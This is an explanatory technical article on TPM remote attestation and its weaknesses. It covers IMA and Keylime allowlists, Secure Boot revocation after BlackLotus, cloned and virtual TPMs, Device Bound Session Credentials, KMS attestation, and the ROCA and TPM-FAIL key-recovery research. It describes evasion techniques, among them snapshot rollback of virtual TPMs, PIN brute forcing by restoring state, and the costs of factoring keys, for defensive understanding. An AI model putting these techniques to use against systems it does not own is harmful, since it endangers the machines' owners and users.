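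Building and maintaining the allowlist takes more effort than the attestation exchange. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* advises administrators to build the list on an encrypted computer with no network connection, because malware already present could get its own hash onto it. Updates then make the list outdated. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail Keylime's checks. Distributors can sign the files in an update so administrators need not list each hash, but *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out that software packages also contain scripts that change the system's configuration during installation. It proposes a repository that rewrites packages so that installing them always makes the same, predictable changes.

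Windows relies more on blocking unapproved programs than on recording what runs. A company can use App Control for Business to allow programs by publisher, hash or location, and a component called Code Integrity enforces the policy. A related feature, Memory Integrity, uses virtualisation to protect the kernel. Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) note in *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture* that neither feature can convince a distant verifier that the machine started cleanly. Windows has separate boot attestation for that, which can report whether Code Integrity was on. But Windows doesn't normally give the verifier a TPM-backed list of every program that has run, so the verifier has to trust that the machine enforced its own policy.

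### Approved code that an attacker takes over

A browser with a security flaw has the same hash on disk before and after a malicious web page takes control of it. Gedela and Yaswanth tested this kind of attack by using a debugger to write into a running program's memory and, separately, by putting new code into memory that did not come from any file. Their server accepted the machine both times, as they had predicted. Such attacks would leave register 10 at 39 in the toy example. The IMA documentation puts them outside the system's scope, because IMA checks a file when a program first accesses it and does not check memory afterwards.

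A match against an allowlist of hashes identifies the code that the machine loaded, but does not show that the code is free of flaws or will behave well on every input.

Good design can limit the damage. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues built an email filter between a restricted network and a more open one (*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, 2026). The filter starts new processes for each message, so a crafted message can take over only the processes that handle it, and those processes end afterwards. They wrote the filter in OCaml, which prevents many memory errors.

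Other methods examine the program while it runs. Bohling and colleagues describe DRIVE, which compares a program's image in memory with the image its file should have produced. They consider it complex and tied to particular hardware. Control-flow integrity checks the jumps a program makes and stops the program if one goes somewhere its code does not allow. Control-flow attestation instead records the jumps and sends a signed summary to a verifier. The record can grow very large in an ordinary program. An attacker can also do harm without changing the program's jumps, for example by altering the account number in a payment the program was going to make anyway.

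### Scripts

A Python script is a text file that the Python interpreter runs. IMA measures a script that a user runs directly. But if the user starts the interpreter and gives it the script's name, IMA by default may measure only the interpreter, which is on the allowlist. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, raised this with Linux developers in February 2025. IMA can measure every file that programs read, but Wang's group expected this to create an unmanageable load, because the kernel cannot identify which of those files contain code.

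Linux now lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether a script may run before executing it, and IMA can measure or appraise the script at that point. Salaün (2024), in *Script execution control*, described the aim as having direct and indirect execution lead to the same result, and pointed to a trial version for Python. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, an administrator can set a flag on a process to indicate that it should interpret only files that pass. But each interpreter has to be changed to make the check, and an interpreter that ignores the flag will still run files that fail.

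Even if the interpreter cooperates, another program may change a script after the check but before the script runs. In August 2025 Salaün proposed another kernel flag that would block such writes. An approved script can also download text and run it as code without saving it as a file. Bohling and colleagues report that IMA's known measurement gaps include input piped into a program and small programs loaded into the kernel.

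Windows has the same problem with its own interpreters. Under App Control, PowerShell runs unapproved scripts in a restricted form of the language, but a company also has to consider every other approved program that can execute instructions from a file.

### Configuration and data

Thomas and colleagues' email filter reads a configuration file that determines which messages it releases. An intruder who changes the file can make the approved program leak secret messages without changing the program's hash. The researchers therefore hash the configuration file too, and they use SELinux, a Linux module that can restrict even the administrator account, to stop other programs from altering it.

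IMA's usual policy measures files that the administrator account opens for reading. This covers many system settings, but not those that an ordinary user's program reads. *PDRIMA* (2025) lists an extension that measures such text files. A file can also pass appraisal under the wrong name. If someone renames the Linux command `mv`, which moves files, to `rm`, the name of the command that deletes them, the file still passes, although the measurement log shows the unexpected name.

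Hashing can check settings that should stay the same, but not a database or incoming email, because nobody can know their correct hashes in advance. A mail program, or an AI agent that acts on text it reads, can run only approved code and still do something harmful because of its input.

### Files that IMA does not hash again

To save time, IMA doesn't record a file again every time the user opens it. When the user opens the payroll program a second time, register 10 stays at 39. Wang described two ways this can mislead a verifier.

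The first depends on Keylime's option to ignore chosen directories. A malicious program run from an ignored directory appears in the log, but the verifier skips the entry. If the attacker then moves the file to a directory that the verifier checks, on the same file system, IMA treats it as already measured and adds no new entry. The program can keep running unnoticed until the machine restarts.

The second concerns updates. Suppose a server ran a vulnerable version of a program in March, when that version was still permitted, and received a repaired version in April. If an intruder starts the old version again in May and the server has not restarted since March, the log gains no new entry, so the verifier cannot detect the forbidden launch.

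In a more serious attack, Bohling and colleagues modified a disk to supply the genuine program when IMA hashed it and an altered one when the kernel read it again. IMA recorded the genuine program's hash and allowed the altered program to run, even with appraisal on. The attacker has to control the disk or its firmware, perhaps through a supplier or a repair technician. The computer also has to read the file again, which happens when it has too little memory to keep the first copy.

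They tested this on a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory. With a 768 MiB program, too large to fit in memory, the disk altered 201,202 of 201,216 pages of memory. For smaller programs, they waited two minutes while another program used up memory. The table shows the average share of the program's test data that the disk altered when the data was stored with the code.

| Program size | Other program uses 128 MiB | 256 MiB | 384 MiB |
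| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MiB | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 64 MiB | 1% | 64% | 100% |
| 256 MiB | 48% | 84% | 100% |

A modern office laptop has far more memory, so it would seldom meet these conditions by chance. Bohling and colleagues think the attack is more realistic against small industrial controllers. They also acknowledge that IMA was not originally designed to cover malicious disks.

An immutable system image prevents the substitution. The maker builds a read-only disk image and a tree of hashes over its blocks, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it from disk. LinuxFest Northwest's *Trust only your code and data* (2022) describes a project that uses this Linux feature, dm-verity, to run only code of known origin. ChromeOS also uses it. A 4 GiB image has 1,048,576 blocks of 4,096 bytes, and one block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes. Three levels of hashes can cover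 128 × 128 × 128 = 2,097,152 blocks, so the kernel needs at most three hash blocks to check any block of the image. If the boot process also measures the hash at the top of the tree, a verifier can recognise the whole image from that one value.

This approach is less flexible, because nobody can install a program into the image and each update needs a new image. Users' documents and downloads have to go elsewhere, so the system still needs a rule against running programs from there. Encrypting the disk in a way that detects changes would also defeat the malicious disk, and would be easier to add to an existing machine.

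### The time between checks

If a verifier checks a machine every hour, malware may have most of an hour to work. More frequent checks reduce that time, but how much evidence remains afterwards depends on the attack. Malware that starts from a file leaves an entry in register 10, even if it deletes itself a minute later, so the next check reveals it. By then it may have sent the payroll data elsewhere. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* reported that Keylime could detect an unlisted script in under a second.

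A change in memory leaves no such entry. Thomas and colleagues use a tool called LKIM to check the running kernel's code and internal tables for changes that an intruder would need to keep control. When they loaded a malicious module into the kernel, the next check detected it. However, an intruder can alter the kernel, use the alteration and undo it between checks.

Attestation slowed the machine only slightly. A complete attestation took 5.48 seconds, of which LKIM took 5.05. When the machine repeated it every 15 seconds, the email filter handled 82,956 messages in ten minutes instead of 84,060, a loss of 1.3%. Compiling a Linux kernel took 2.3% longer. The prototype used a software-emulated TPM, and a real one would probably add to the attestation time. Gedela and Yaswanth's TPM took 2.1 seconds to produce a single quote.

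Thomas and colleagues check the kernel before the programs that depend on it. If they checked the programs first, a corrupted kernel could return false results about a program, and the intruder could then repair the kernel before it was checked. Checking the kernel first still fails against an attacker who can corrupt it in the few seconds after its check, but they assume that no attacker can time an intrusion so precisely.

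They also assume that the attacker has not studied their system. LKIM gets its information from the kernel it examines, so a kernel modified with LKIM in mind could give it false data. They showed that a corrupted kernel can switch IMA off, after which an attacker could replace LKIM with a dummy that always reports good results. Even a short intrusion could have lasting effects, because the attacker could copy a secret that authorises use of the attestation key. They recommend running LKIM in a separate virtual machine, as an older version did, and changing Linux so that the secret is no longer needed. *PDRIMA* finds that other extensions of IMA also depend on a sound kernel.

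### BlackLotus

An attacker who runs code before the kernel starts can undermine all of these checks. BlackLotus, the Windows malware that got past Secure Boot with a signed but vulnerable boot loader, did this. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) says BlackLotus needs administrator rights or physical access. An attacker would therefore use it mainly to keep control of a machine they already had access to.

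A PC's firmware has a list of keys it accepts and a list of keys and programs it forbids, and the vulnerable loader was not on the forbidden list. Even after a repaired loader was published, an attacker could bring a copy of the old one. Only revoking the old loader, by adding it to the forbidden list, could stop it from starting. Microsoft had to weigh this against the fact that PCs still using the old loaders would no longer start.

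Monitoring behaviour can catch malware that a signature check accepts. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues' system, Peacock, records which firmware services are used by programs that run early in boot, and sends a TPM-protected record to a server. It detected BlackLotus and three other UEFI bootkits. But the monitor has to be part of the firmware and load before any third-party drivers, so it would be hard to add to PCs already in use.

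### Three years of revocation

Microsoft released its first protections in May 2023, and administrators had to turn them on by hand. It first tried to list the vulnerable loaders one by one, then in April 2024 switched to the broader method of blocking the 2011 certificate it had used to sign all its earlier Windows boot loaders. The full change has four steps.

1. Add a certificate from 2023 to the firmware's accepted list.
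2. Install a boot loader signed under the new certificate.
3. Put the 2011 certificate on the forbidden list.
4. Store a minimum version number in the firmware. The new boot loader compares its own version with that number and refuses to run if it is too old.

The fourth step lets Microsoft retire later loaders without replacing the certificate again. It depends on the loader checking itself, so it can't stop the older loaders that lack the check, but the third step blocks those.

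Installing the Windows updates does not by itself complete the change. Microsoft now takes the first two steps automatically on some PCs, but the revocation in step 3 was still optional in August 2026. In its notice at that time, Microsoft gave no date for making it compulsory but promised at least six months' warning. If Microsoft keeps that promise, compulsory revocation can't begin before February 2027, almost four years after the first protections.

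The notice lists some of the reasons for the delay. Some firmware fails to update its lists. Some VMware virtual machines would no longer start after the change, and Microsoft blocked the change on Arm-based PCs with faulty Qualcomm firmware. Some PCs may prompt for the recovery key to their encrypted disk. Once a PC has forbidden the old certificate, reformatting the disk doesn't reverse this, and old recovery drives stop working.

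The 2011 certificates also began to expire in 2026. The one that authorises changes to both firmware lists expired in the middle of the year, according to Microsoft. The trade site System Center Dudes reports that the certificate for Windows boot loaders expired in October, and warns administrators that installing the 2023 certificates is only part of the protection against BlackLotus. Microsoft cannot issue new signatures under the expired certificate, but firmware generally keeps accepting old signatures until the certificate is on the forbidden list.

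A company with its own verifier can enforce revocation before Microsoft makes it compulsory. Register 7 covers the firmware's accepted and forbidden lists, so the verifier can tell whether a PC has forbidden the 2011 certificate and refuse access to any PC that hasn't. The same check catches a PC whose user has reset the lists to their factory values, a recovery step Microsoft gives for machines that won't start.

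## Copied machines and copied credentials: what a hardware key prevents

A verifier can enforce its rules only if it can identify the machine that is answering. The files on a disk can't identify a machine, because an administrator can write one disk image (an exact copy of a disk's contents) onto a thousand laptops, and a thief can do the same with a stolen backup. Every copy has the original's files but lacks the key inside the original machine's TPM.

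### Why the copy cannot answer

A TPM has little storage, so most of the keys it makes are kept on the ordinary disk, in files called key blobs. The TPM encrypts each blob with a storage key that never leaves the TPM. When a program needs a signature, it sends the blob to the TPM, which decrypts the signing key internally, uses it and returns only the signature.

A toy example, using remainders on division by 101, shows what happens to a copied key. Suppose a laptop's signing key is 12 and its TPM's storage key is 60. The TPM encrypts the signing key by adding the two numbers, so the encrypted key on the disk is 72. A thief copies the whole disk to a second laptop, whose TPM has the storage key 35. The programs start as usual. Then a server sends the nonce 9, and the correct reply is the signing key multiplied by the nonce.

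- The original laptop computes 72 − 60 = 12, and 12 × 9 = 108 leaves the remainder 7, which is correct.
- The copy computes 72 − 35 = 37, and 37 × 9 = 333 leaves the remainder 30, which is wrong.

A recorded 7 won't help the thief either, because the next nonce will differ. Unlike the toy, a real TPM detects that another TPM made the blob and won't load it. Anyone who sees both 9 and 7 can also work out that the toy key is 12, whereas real signatures don't reveal the key.

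All this assumes the TPM generated the signing key itself. If an administrator made the key in ordinary software and then imported it, the original file may still be on another disk.

The same argument works with other hardware. *QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators* (2026) proposes keeping a user's login keys in an encrypted file that the user can synchronise between computers. The software can reconstruct the file's master key only with a separate hardware token. A thief who steals the computer without the token cannot open the file, and one who steals both still needs the token's PIN.

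### Copying code, copying identity and borrowing the key

It is easy to conclude from this that a TPM prevents cloning, but that is true of only one kind.

The TPM does not stop anyone from copying code. The second laptop in the example runs every program on the disk, and further copies would too. A copied game cheat or web-scraping bot works without its original TPM, unless it needs a service that requires proof from that TPM. A software maker can make a program depend on the TPM, for example by encrypting part of it with a key sealed to one TPM, but one customer who extracts the decrypted program can then share it.

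A TPM prevents another machine from passing as the original as long as the TPM's key stays secret. Researchers have extracted keys from some TPMs, and a machine with an extracted key can answer any nonce as the original would.

An attacker can also use the key without copying it. Malware on the original laptop can request a signature from the TPM and send the result anywhere. The TPM cannot distinguish this request from one made by the owner's programs. However, the attacker can use the key only while the malware is running on the laptop, and so loses access when the owner removes the malware or switches the laptop off.

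Many users want to copy their own credentials. A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) distinguishes four levels of access to a passkey: confined to a single device, synced between a user's devices, shared with other people, or exported as plain text. It rates the single-device passkey as the most secure, because even a thief who had the device would struggle to extract the key. But the passkey is lost if the device breaks, which is presumably why so many people accept syncing.

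### Stolen cookies

A passkey protects only the login. After the login, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends back with each request. Anyone who has the string can use the account without the password or the second factor, because the user has already supplied both. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) lists Lumma, RedLine and Vidar among the malware that steals these cookies.

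Browsers can't reliably prevent cookie theft with software, because malware running with the user's rights can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) concede in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that this is true on every operating system. Google, their employer, used to look for signs of stolen cookies after the theft, but persistent attackers could often evade detection.

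Under Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a thief can still copy a session cookie, but it expires within minutes, and only a browser that can use a key in the original device can renew it. W3C, the web's main standards body, published a first draft of the protocol, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, in August 2025.

1. The user logs in. The server's reply includes a `Secure-Session-Registration` header, which gives an address for registration and usually a challenge.
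2. The browser has the TPM generate a key pair for this session alone. It sends the public key to that address, with a signature over the challenge.
3. The server stores the public key with the session and sets a short-lived cookie. It also tells the browser which pages need the cookie and where to renew it.
4. The browser uses the cookie as it would any other. When the cookie has expired, the browser holds back the user's next request and contacts the renewal address.
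5. The server answers with a fresh challenge, and the TPM signs it.
6. The server checks the signature against the stored public key and sets a new cookie. The browser then sends the request it was holding.

The server can also supply the next challenge in advance, which saves a round trip at step 5. Most of the website needs no changes, because its pages still only check for a cookie. Signing once per renewal rather than once per request reduces the load on the TPM, which is slow and shared by every program on the machine.

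Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* gives web developers an example in which a cookie that lasts ten minutes replaces one that lasts 30 days. If the server sets the short cookie at 10:00 and malware copies it at 10:04, the thief can use it for six minutes. A copy of the old cookie could have worked for up to 30 days. Report URI, a company that collects security reports from websites, uses a limit of five minutes.

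### What malware on the device can still do

Malware that stays on the machine can keep the session open for its operator by copying each new cookie as it arrives or by requesting signatures itself. The W3C draft lists this among the things DBSC will not prevent, since any program running as the user can probably use the key. The draft's editors hope that malware forced to work on the victim's own machine will be easier to detect. A more certain benefit is that removing the malware ends the theft within minutes, whereas a thief with an ordinary cookie can keep using it for weeks after the owner cleans the machine.

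Even that benefit disappears if the malware was present at login and could tamper with the browser. It can then register its own key, either in ordinary software or in a TPM that the attacker owns, and the attacker can use the session for as long as it lasts.

The server can't detect the substitution because DBSC does not include attestation. The browser sends a public key without a certificate showing what hardware holds it. The credential activation exchange that companies use for enrolment would expose a software key, but it would also let websites recognise the computer. Ackerman and colleagues chose privacy, giving each session its own key so that two websites cannot compare keys to follow one person. The draft states that DBSC gives a website no guarantee about the device or its condition. DBSC doesn't require a TPM, and Google is considering software keys for devices without secure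 hardware.

Many sites let users sign in with an account they hold elsewhere, which leaves a further gap. The site that holds the account usually doesn't ask for a password again if the user is already logged in, so malware that arrives after the login can go through the sign-in process unseen and start a session on the second site under its own key. The draft's proposed fix is to make the second site's session use the same key as the first site's session, which the TPM created before the malware arrived. Ackerman and colleagues still described this as work in progress in April 2026.

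The fallbacks used when a device or server has a problem are another weak point. If a device has no secure key storage, the user gets an ordinary session and cookie. If the TPM is busy or the renewal address is down, Chrome may send a request without the short-lived cookie. Rubery suggests that sites keep a second, long-lived cookie for such moments and require the short-lived one for anything sensitive. A site that accepts the long-lived cookie everywhere would undo the protection, since a thief could steal that one instead.

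### Deployment and effect

Google announced DBSC in April 2024, ran two public trials, and released it in Chrome 146 for Windows in April 2026. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme uses Chrome's release notes to trace the gradual rollout, which began with version 145 on Windows and version 147 on Macs, where the key is in Apple's Secure Enclave. According to Google's 28 May notice, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), DBSC is now on by default in Chrome on Windows for users of Workspace, the company's office suite.

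Few other companies have followed so far. Report URI began with its own staff in May 2026, offered DBSC to 1% of logins in July, and reached all of them on 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions had a device key, Helme (2026) reported in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*. He cautions that most of the company's users are developers and security professionals, whose browser choices are unusual. The web host Vercel started a slow rollout in November. Its chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, told users that apps connecting to Vercel accounts had needed many special cases, and that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported the protocol. For other browsers, Vercel is working on a substitute that Ubl described as less secure.

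None of this shows how much theft DBSC prevents. Helme's 67.7% is the share of sessions that had the protection. Google has reported a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but it gave no figure and did not describe the comparison. A better test may be possible on Macs, where Helme found that Google had put some users, including him, in a control group with the key service switched off. If Google published theft rates for both groups, outsiders could judge the effect. Thieves may also be moving to unprotected sessions, which would make the theft rate fall more for protected sessions than for all sessions combined.

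### Emulated Windows activation servers

Microsoft is using the TPM against copied servers as well as copied sessions. Large organisations activate Windows through the Key Management Service (KMS). Each PC contacts a local server, the KMS host, which confirms that the organisation has a licence. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* allows the host to be any physical or virtual machine running a supported version of Windows. The host's identity has not depended on hardware, so people have cloned real hosts and written programs that imitate them.

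Copied identities have also caused trouble for honest administrators using KMS. A KMS host activates desktop PCs only after it has counted 25 of them, and it distinguishes them by an identifier stored in Windows. If an administrator copies a badly prepared disk image to 30 PCs, they all have the same identifier and the host counts them as one. Microsoft's *Guidelines for troubleshooting the Key Management Service (KMS)* describes this as a common problem.

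In July 2026 Microsoft announced KMS Hardware-Secured. Before a host can activate anything, it will have to use its TPM to prove its hardware identity to Microsoft and show that nobody has tampered with it. Copying the host's disk will not be enough to make a second host, and a program that imitates a host will lack an accepted TPM key.

The rule was not yet in force when Notebookcheck covered the announcement that month. Windows Server 2025 was due to start showing administrators in August whether their hosts were ready. Attestation becomes compulsory only with the next long-term release of Windows Server.

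Outside companies, the main people affected are users of pirated Windows. TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* (2026) describes one method, from a group called Massgrave, in which a PC contacts a fake KMS host over the internet every six months. Hardware attestation could end this, but only if the PC accepts only hosts that Microsoft has verified. Versions of Windows that accept the old protocol would probably still accept fake ones. A genuine host with a genuine TPM could also activate strangers' PCs if its owner let them connect. Those strangers would be borrowing the key, and Microsoft could at most notice and withdraw its approval of the host.

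Pirates may not need a host. TechSpot reports that a newer Massgrave method, TSforge, is said to bypass the whole Windows activation system. A TPM in the server can't prevent this if the owner of a PC can change how the PC checks for a licence.

Microsoft has told companies how to prepare physical hosts and has promised guidance on virtual hosts, which are harder to secure because their TPMs are software.

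### A virtual TPM is data

A virtual machine is a computer that software called a hypervisor simulates on a physical host. The hypervisor also supplies the machine's virtual TPM, whose keys, registers and counters are data that the host stores and can copy. The argument about the disk image therefore fails if whoever copies the virtual machine also gets its TPM state and can decrypt it.

If an administrator clones a virtual server together with its TPM state, both copies have the same endorsement key, attestation key and sealed secrets. Either can decrypt the disk and answer a fresh nonce with a valid signature, so the two copies look like one healthy machine to the verifier. Cloning a virtual desktop this way while its browser is logged in would also copy the key for the DBSC session, so either copy could renew the cookie.

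Restoring a snapshot, a saved state of the machine, causes a different problem because it can return the TPM to an earlier state. A TPM limits how many wrong PINs a person can try. If it locks after ten wrong guesses, someone who can restore snapshots might try nine, restore the earlier state and try nine more. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so 1,111 restorations would be enough to try them all.

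Someone who controls the hypervisor can also break the rule that a boot register cannot return to an earlier value. In the earlier example, the register held 26 after a clean start and 30 after an infected one. A dishonest host operator could save the TPM's state at 26, let the machine restart with the infected kernel, and then restore the saved state. The virtual TPM would sign 26 while the infected kernel was running. Hypervisors normally restore the disk, memory and TPM together, so an ordinary user of snapshots would not cause this by accident.

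### How hypervisor makers handle copies

Hypervisor makers encrypt the virtual TPM's state, so copying a virtual machine's files is not enough to use its TPM elsewhere. Microsoft's Hyper-V creates two certificates on each host, one for encryption and one for signing, and ties the virtual TPMs to them. Windows Report's *Microsoft Shares Crucial vTPM Certificate Guidance for Hyper-V Admins* warns that a machine moved without its certificates can become stuck. Microsoft's guidance, also covered in Neowin's *Microsoft shares detailed guide to meet Windows 11 TPM requirements*, explains how to transfer the certificates.

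This stops a thief who takes only the files, but not the host's administrator, who can export the certificates. Any hypervisor that can move a virtual machine also makes it possible to copy one, because moving means copying the machine's state to another host and then deleting the original. A dishonest administrator only has to skip the deletion.

One remedy is to take the keys away from that administrator. Entrust (2024) sells a separate key server for virtual TPMs, which a security officer manages. Windows Server 2016 was stricter with what Microsoft called shielded virtual machines. A guardian service released the keys to unlock such a machine only to hosts that had passed attestation themselves (Kumar, *Configuring Key Protection for the Host Guardian Service in Windows Server 2016*), so the virtual TPM depended on checks of the physical host. But two approved hosts could presumably both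 have received the keys, so the arrangement did more to limit where copies could run than how many there were.

Microsoft's newer design, Trusted Launch, also encrypts the TPM's state in storage. Microsoft first announced that the state would follow a virtual machine to other hosts in the same cluster. Microsoft's *TVM in Windows Admin Center* describes the preview of 17 November 2026, which does not support clusters or allow anyone to move a Trusted Launch virtual machine to another server.

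VMware's vSphere 8 lets the administrator choose whether a cloned virtual machine gets a copy of the original's TPM, with all its secrets, or a new, empty one. A new TPM gives the clone its own identity but cannot open anything sealed to the old TPM, so an encrypted Windows disk will need its recovery key. Copying the TPM avoids this problem, but a verifier then cannot tell the two machines apart.

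### Telling a virtual TPM from a chip

An emulator, a program that imitates a TPM, can report any manufacturer's name, generate an endorsement key and produce quotes with mathematically valid signatures.

Someone who writes a software TPM can't produce a chip maker's certificate for its endorsement key, so a verifier that requires a physical TPM follows the chain of certificates from that key to its root. If the chain ends at Infineon, Intel or AMD, that company vouches for a TPM it made. If it ends at a cloud provider, the TPM is virtual, and the security of its secrets depends on the provider. If it ends at a certificate that the machine's owner created, it proves nothing to anyone who doesn't already trust the owner.

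SPIRL states in its documentation that no emulator or copied key can pass its hardware check, but under the rules described there, an emulator passes if the administrator's list of key hashes or trusted authorities covers it. Accepting emulators is useful for testing, but in a live system it lets anyone who copies the emulator's files copy the machine's identity too.

Administrators who use Trusted Launch must explicitly choose to trust the attestation keys of its virtual TPMs. They do this by copying the keys' root certificate from the local server into the policy of Azure Attestation, Microsoft's verification service, which then accepts keys issued under that certificate. This is reasonable for a company checking virtual machines on its own server, but an outside bank would have little reason to trust the same root.

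The certificate chain can't show how many copies of a machine exist, because a virtual machine and its clone present the same genuine certificate.

### Counters that expose a copy

A counter can sometimes show a verifier that two machines share a key. The passkey standard, WebAuthn, lets the device that holds a passkey count its signatures and include the number in each one. The website stores the last number and treats the next one as a possible sign of a copied key if it is not higher.

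Suppose an attacker copies a passkey when its counter is at 40. If the owner then logs in three times, the website's record rises to 43, and the website detects a conflict when the attacker's copy signs with 41. If the attacker logs in first, the website accepts 41 from the copy and detects the conflict only at the owner's next login, which is also numbered 41. By then the attacker may already have emptied the account. In both cases, the conflict shows that two devices have the key, but not which of them belongs to the owner.

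An attacker who has extracted the key can report any count, such as 5,000, and be sure of getting in. The owner's next login will still look wrong, which will reveal the attack. Synced passkeys usually lack this protection because several devices deliberately hold the same key and have no common count. They report zero each time, so the website skips the comparison.

Similarly, TPM quotes include a count of how often the TPM has been reset and a clock that advances while the TPM has power. If someone restores an old snapshot of a virtual TPM, both return to earlier values, which a verifier that keeps records can detect. Clones are harder to detect because the clocks of two copies that run without interruption advance at the same rate, so each new quote shows a later time than the last, whichever copy sent it. Their reset counts differ only after one copy restarts and the other doesn't.

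A server can do better by issuing a new random secret at every contact and asking for it at the next one. The original and the copy start with the same secret. Whichever connects first receives a replacement, and the other then presents the old one. An attacker can't skip ahead, because the next secret is unpredictable. However, a lost network message or a backup restored after a disk failure can leave a legitimate machine with an old secret. A company that locks out every machine with an old number or secret will lock out some of its own staff, so it may prefer to ask for a new login and look into the cause.

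All these methods work only if both copies contact the same server. An attacker who clones a virtual machine to read its encrypted disk can start the clone offline. The virtual TPM will then release the disk key, and no verifier will receive a number to compare.

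## Secret keys recovered from TPMs: three research attacks

A physical TPM has no state file for an administrator to copy, so anyone who wants a second machine to pass as the first needs the private keys inside the TPM. No command returns those keys, but researchers have recovered some by computing them from public keys, by measuring how long TPMs took to sign, or by disturbing a processor's power supply.

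### ROCA: private keys from public keys

An RSA private key depends on two large secret primes, p and q, and the public key contains their product, N. If the primes are random and large enough, nobody has a practical way to recover them from N. But a small chip takes a long time to find random primes, so some chip makers construct them from a formula.

Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, used a formula that left too little to chance. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked it out in 2017 without seeing Infineon's code, from statistical patterns in a large number of keys. Every prime had this form:

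`p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)`

Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. For 2048-bit keys, M is the product of the first 126 primes. Only k and a are secret.

A toy version with M = 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 shows the weakness. Powers of 65537 leave only the remainders 1, 17, 19 and 23 when divided by 30, so the formula can produce the primes 47 (30 + 17) and 79 (60 + 19), but never 37 or 41. The product of 47 and 79 is 3,713, which leaves the remainder 23. The product of any two primes from the formula also leaves one of these four remainders, so anyone can spot a suspicious public key without knowing its primes. In the toy version, half of all ordinary keys would look suspicious by chance. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2^154, and the check takes microseconds.

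The formula also reduces the number of candidate primes, from 2^256 to 2^99 for a 512-bit key. An attacker can guess a, which gives the remainder, and then compute the rest of the prime using Don Coppersmith's method. For a 2048-bit key, this would take about 2^255 guesses, but Nemec and colleagues reduced the number to about 2^34 by replacing M with one of its divisors. At 0.212 seconds per guess, one processor core would need up to 140.8 years, but the work divides easily, so a thousand cores would need at most about 51 days.

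| Key size | Longest time on one core | Highest cost on rented computers, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8.13 × 10^27 |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 × 10^9 years | $3.66 × 10^11 |

On average, an attacker would need half of these amounts. The 3072-bit keys are harder to break than the 4096-bit ones because Infineon used the same M for them as for 2048-bit keys, so the formula fixes a smaller share of each prime.

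The researchers factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. They did not run a full search at 2048 bits, the size TPMs used. Instead, they generated 137,000 keys on a card, picked 24 that they knew the search would factor early, and used those runs to check their estimate.

They also examined 41 laptop models with TPMs and found weak keys in 10. Every Infineon TPM they found in a model from 2013 or later was affected. An attacker can compute a weak private key from the public key alone. With the private endorsement key, the attacker can complete credential activation for an attestation key made in ordinary software, and a company will enrol it. With the private storage key, they can decrypt the TPM's key blobs. In the earlier toy example, a thief who learned that the storage key was 60 could turn the 72 on the disk back into the signing key, 12. With the private attestation key, they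 can sign false quotes.

Nemec and colleagues expected repairs to be slow, because many devices keep the faulty library in read-only memory and a company can hardly replace one chip on a laptop's motherboard. Infineon offered firmware updates for many of its TPMs, but an update can't strengthen keys that the old code has already generated. Where an update was impossible, owners could generate a key elsewhere and import it, but a copy of that key would have existed outside the chip.

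### TPM-FAIL: private keys from signing times

TPMs can also sign with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. For each signature the TPM picks a new secret number, k, and computes

`s = (h + d × r) / k`

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and r is a second number that the TPM publishes with s. The arithmetic uses remainders on division by a fixed, public number. In a toy version with 101 as that number, suppose h is 9, r is 5 and s is 93. Anyone who learns that k was 4 can compute 93 × 4 = 372, which leaves 69, then subtract 9 to get 60 and divide by 5. The private key is 12.

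A TPM keeps k, the random number used in each signature, secret, but some TPMs finished signing sooner when k began with zeros. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues used this timing difference in *TPM-FAIL* (2019) to pick out signatures with a small k. One such signature gives little information about the private key d. With enough of them, only the right d makes every k small, and a standard technique for finding short vectors in a lattice can find it. They needed 78 signatures in which k began with four zero bits, or 35 with eight, which gave them 312 or 280 known bits, slightly more than the 256 bits of the key.

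The researchers tested five computers with Intel's firmware TPM and three with separate chips, from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton. Signing times on the Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs leaked enough information to recover keys. Infineon's signing times also varied, but the researchers found no way to exploit the variation, and Nuvoton's were constant for ECDSA. RSA signing times varied on the Intel and Nuvoton TPMs, though apparently too little to reveal a whole key.

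| Attacker's position | TPM | ECDSA signatures needed | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator on the machine | STMicroelectronics chip | about 40,000 | 80 minutes |
| Administrator on the machine | Intel firmware | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Ordinary user on the machine | Intel firmware | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Same local network, test server | Intel firmware | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
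| Same local network, VPN server | Intel firmware | 44,032 | just over 5 hours |

In the local experiments, an administrator could load a custom driver to time the TPM precisely. An ordinary user needed no special equipment, but did need more signatures because the measurements were noisier. Moghimi and colleagues also timed the command that produces quotes, using a related signature scheme, and recovered the signing key from 1,040 signatures on an Intel TPM, so the attestation exchange itself could leak the key it depends on.

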